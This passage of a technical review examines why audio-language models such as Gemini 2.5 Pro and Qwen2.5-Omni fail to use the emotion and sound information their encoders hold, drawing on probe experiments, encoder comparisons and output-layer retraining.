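| Clips | Gemini 2.5 Pro: text / sound / both | Qwen2.5-Omni: text / sound / both | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 96.6% / 34.9% / 41.7% | 85.4% / 34.0% / 19.8% | 16.9% |
| Words and tone agree | 38.8% / 37.6% / 40.2% | 36.4% / 36.6% / 38.6% | 26.5% |
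| Words and tone conflict | 31.8% / 36.9% / 42.6% | 34.0% / 38.5% / 39.1% | 39.0% |
| No words | – / 15.7% / – | – / 22.7% / – | 32.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen". The scores of 96.6% and 34.9% in the first row come from different tasks, so the gap between them supports this conclusion less strongly than it appears to. When a model is given only a neutral transcript, the correct answer is always "neutral", so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 100%.

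Chen and colleagues provide a way to check for this. If a model names emotion $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its answers, and a share $q_i$ of the clips have that label, then shuffling its answers at random would give an expected accuracy of

$$\sum_i p_i\, q_i .$$

Gemini's 96.6% is the same as this baseline, so the score shows no skill at matching answers to clips. Its 34.9% from sound is above the baseline of 12.8%, so Gemini does respond to tone, though not very accurately.

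The drop in Qwen2.5-Omni's score is better evidence for the complaint. Adding a neutral transcript cut its accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the audio was unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the same addition, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally. All the models did poorly on laughs and sighs, for which Gemini usually answered "neutral".

LISTEN scores only the final answers, so it can't show which stage is responsible. Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder began as Whisper large-v3. In EmoBox, a small classifier on the original large-v3 did far better on CREMA-D, one of the sources of LISTEN's neutral sentences. The comparison is rough because that classifier was trained on labelled CREMA-D clips, but it gives a reason to examine the other stages too.

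### Five encoders, one language model

Jo and colleagues first tested whether Whisper's training was the problem by replacing Whisper with encoders from three audio codecs. Codecs compress sound and then rebuild it, so their encoders have to keep acoustic detail that a transcript leaves out. If Whisper were discarding information about the voice and background sounds, the codec encoders should do better on emotion and sound captions.

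Each frozen encoder fed the same frozen language model, Qwen3.5-4B, through its own separately trained projector. Of the training clips, 65% were for transcription, 25% for sound captioning and 10% for emotion recognition. CIDEr scores a caption by the phrases it shares with reference captions, and gives rare phrases more weight.

| Encoder | Parameters | Word errors | Emotion, macro-F1 | Sound captions, CIDEr |
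|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small | 88 million | 7.1% | 0.462 | 0.847 |
| Whisper Tiny | 8 million | 8.8% | 0.444 | 0.685 |
| DAC-VAE | 28 million | 20.5% | 0.400 | 0.235 |
| EnCodec | 7 million | 20.8% | 0.393 | 0.259 |
| WavTokenizer | 8 million | 33.6% | 0.356 | 0.325 |

Both Whisper encoders beat all three codecs on every average. Size doesn't explain this, since Whisper Tiny is smaller than DAC-VAE and about as big as the other two. But the codecs were also trained on different recordings than Whisper, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training on transcripts.

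The captioning average exaggerates Whisper's lead, most of which comes from FSD50K. That dataset's reference captions are built from sound labels, and Whisper Small scored 1.99 on it against 0.79 for the best codec. Without FSD50K, the averages would be about 0.46 for Whisper Small and 0.33 for EnCodec, the best codec.

Whisper's lead on emotion may come from the words, because the two datasets in that average, IEMOCAP and MELD, contain dialogue, and the systems with Whisper transcribe far better. On CREMA-D, whose fixed sentences don't reveal the emotion, the language model chose the right emotion 28% of the time with Whisper Small and 30% with EnCodec. The test used only 264 clips, so the two are effectively tied.

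Whisper's vectors contained more usable information about tone than a codec's, but the language model did not benefit from it. A linear probe on the encoder's own output identified the CREMA-D emotion 59% of the time with Whisper Small and at most 34% of the time with a codec.

### Readable at the last layer, missing from the answer

The same gap appeared on nearly every task. Across 15 tasks covering speech, everyday sounds and music, probes on Whisper Small averaged 83.3%, while the language model's multiple-choice answers averaged 38.1%.

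Jo and colleagues trained probes at points from the encoder to the language model's last layer to trace the information. On tasks other than transcription, the probes' accuracy usually rose between the encoder and the projector, and it stayed well above that of the model's own answers through the last layer.

They also compared vectors for IEMOCAP clips by dividing the average distance between different speakers saying the same words by the average distance between different sentences from the same speaker. For Whisper Small, this ratio rose from 0.84 at the encoder to 0.90 at the end of the language model. For DAC-VAE, it fell from 0.98 to 0.88. In both systems, changing the words moved the vectors somewhat more than changing the speaker did, but the language model had not erased the differences between voices.

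That left the output layer, so Jo and colleagues froze everything except its rows of weights for the answer letters and trained those rows on labelled examples. With ten possible answers, this changes only 25,600 weights. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. The table gives the results for Whisper Small from a follow-up test with separate training and test clips.

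| Task | Original answers | After retraining the letter rows | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 74.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Coughs, laughs and other vocal sounds | 54.0% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| City sounds | 35.2% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Music genre | 13.7% | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| Type of instrument | 14.7% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| Emotion (IEMOCAP) | 57.9% | 64.7% | 64.3% |

Several simpler explanations didn't account for the problem. The model already answered with one of the listed letters 98.5% of the time, and forcing it to always do so added only 0.2 points. Correcting its general preference for certain letters helped little. Replacing the letters with words such as "piano" raised the average of the original answers only from 41.7% to 47.0%, so the arbitrary letters weren't the main problem.

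Jo and colleagues describe the retraining as causal evidence that the output layer is the bottleneck. It does show that a small change to that layer is enough to correct most of the answers. But with everything else frozen, training those rows on labelled examples is almost the same as training a linear probe on $h$. The retrained layer was therefore likely to match the probe, so the close agreement in the last two columns is weaker evidence than it seems.

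The retrained models and the probe also had labelled examples of each task, while the original model answered without them. Its training included transcription, captions and emotion, but no multiple-choice questions about music genre. A better explanation of the failure may be that the model was never trained to connect the information in $h$ with those answers.

Emotion recognition, the exception in the results, supports this reading. It was the only one of the six tasks that the model had been trained on directly, partly with IEMOCAP itself, and the letter rows needed little correction for it. In one test with Whisper Tiny, the model's answers on IEMOCAP were right 79.5% of the time, 23 points above a probe on its last layer. A model can therefore exceed probe accuracy, which Jo and colleagues treat as an upper bound on what the model could use.

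Some information may still be lost between the encoder and the language model's last layer. The instrument probe scored 97% on Whisper Small's encoder but about 60% at that last layer. The two tests used different sets of clips, and the second probe received only one vector, so the size of any loss is unclear.

### Larger encoders and other language models

Jo and colleagues used only the two small English-only Whisper models and mostly one language model with 4 billion parameters. The pattern was the same when they repeated the test with Ministral 3, which has 3 billion parameters. With Whisper Small, the answers averaged 35.5%, the retrained rows 79.6% and the probe 80.1%.

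They left out self-supervised encoders, a gap that Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) partly fill in *SALMONN-2*. They connected five frozen encoder setups to the same language model and trained each system on the same data for 30,000 steps. AF-Whisper is the encoder from Audio Flamingo 3. SPEAR is a self-supervised encoder for both speech and other sounds, and it replaces Whisper and BEATs in the finished SALMONN-2.

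| Encoder | Sound captions, similarity to human ones | Word errors, overlapping voices | Emotion (IEMOCAP) | Same speaker or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and BEATs | 68.3 | 14.8% | 69.1% | 93.2% |
| WavLM and Dasheng | 59.5 | 43.2% | 56.3% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder | 63.6 | 47.2% | 63.1% | 88.6% |
| AF-Whisper | 67.2 | 25.8% | 73.0% | 86.9% |
| SPEAR | 68.1 | 9.7% | 70.5% | 94.7% |

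Self-supervised encoders ranked both high and low. SPEAR was among the best, while the pair of WavLM and Dasheng was the worst on three of the four measures. That pair's 81.0% on speakers is surprising, because both encoders identified speakers much better than Whisper did when tested with small classifiers, called probes. A ranking from probes may therefore not predict which encoder will work best with a language model. The table also doesn't show what Whisper contributed without BEATs.

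The speaker results are further evidence that a model can fail to use information from its encoder. Yang and colleagues tested whether the released Audio Flamingo 3 could tell if two recordings came from the same person. It scored 50.0%, the same as guessing if half the pairs matched. A new system trained on this task with the same encoder, kept frozen, scored 86.9%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the figures were 62.9% and 88.6%. The new systems also had a different language model and connector, but the encoders clearly held information about speakers that the released models didn't use. Yang and colleagues suggest that the original training rarely covered this task.

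The 2026 encoder competition based its ranking on a small language model's answers, so the ranking also depended on both the encoder and the added training.

### Easier to read, with nothing added

A stage that receives only the encoder's output can't add information about the clip, but it can put the information into a form that a simple probe can use. For example, if one number in the encoder's vectors swings widely when the speaker is angry and slightly when the speaker is calm, a later stage could convert the size of the swing into a value that the probe can read directly.

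| Clip | Encoder's number at four moments | Average | Same numbers without the minus signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Calm | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

A probe can separate the clips using the second average but not the first. Removing the minus signs makes the emotion easier to detect, even though it discards information.

Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, measured such an improvement in the bridge, or projector, between a frozen Whisper large-v3 and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Their bridge averages each group of four Whisper vectors, compares the result with all 152,064 token vectors in the language model's vocabulary, and passes the language model a weighted average of the 16 that score highest. They trained the bridge and part of the language model on transcription, emotion and spoken reasoning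 questions.

They then trained linear probes for emotion on 2,063 recordings, almost all of them acted, and tested each probe on speakers it had not trained on. Always naming the most common emotion would score 23.7%.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whisper's vectors, averaged over the clip | 57.6% |
| Counts of the tokens the bridge selected | 63.3% |
| The bridge's output, averaged over the clip | 66.8% |

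Emotion words such as "angry" or "happy" appeared in under 0.1% of the token selections, and the most common choices included "CSS" and "foundation". Through training, the bridge had learned to encode the sound as unrelated pieces of text.

The complete model named the emotion correctly 84.3% of the time, well above any of the probes. It could use the order of the vectors, which is lost in averaging, and its accuracy fell to 52.3% when Hsu and colleagues shuffled them. It had also been trained on more than 53,000 emotional recordings. In Jo and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the gaps between the probes and the model's answers were widest on music tasks that the model had not been trained on.

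The 9-point gain across the bridge may be inflated. Hsu and colleagues separated training and test clips by recording rather than by speaker, so the bridge, unlike the probes, had already been trained on other recordings of the test speakers. They also built a version trained only on transcription, but report no emotion probes for it. Probing that version would show whether connecting Whisper to a language model is enough to make emotion easier to read, or whether the training must also include emotion labels.
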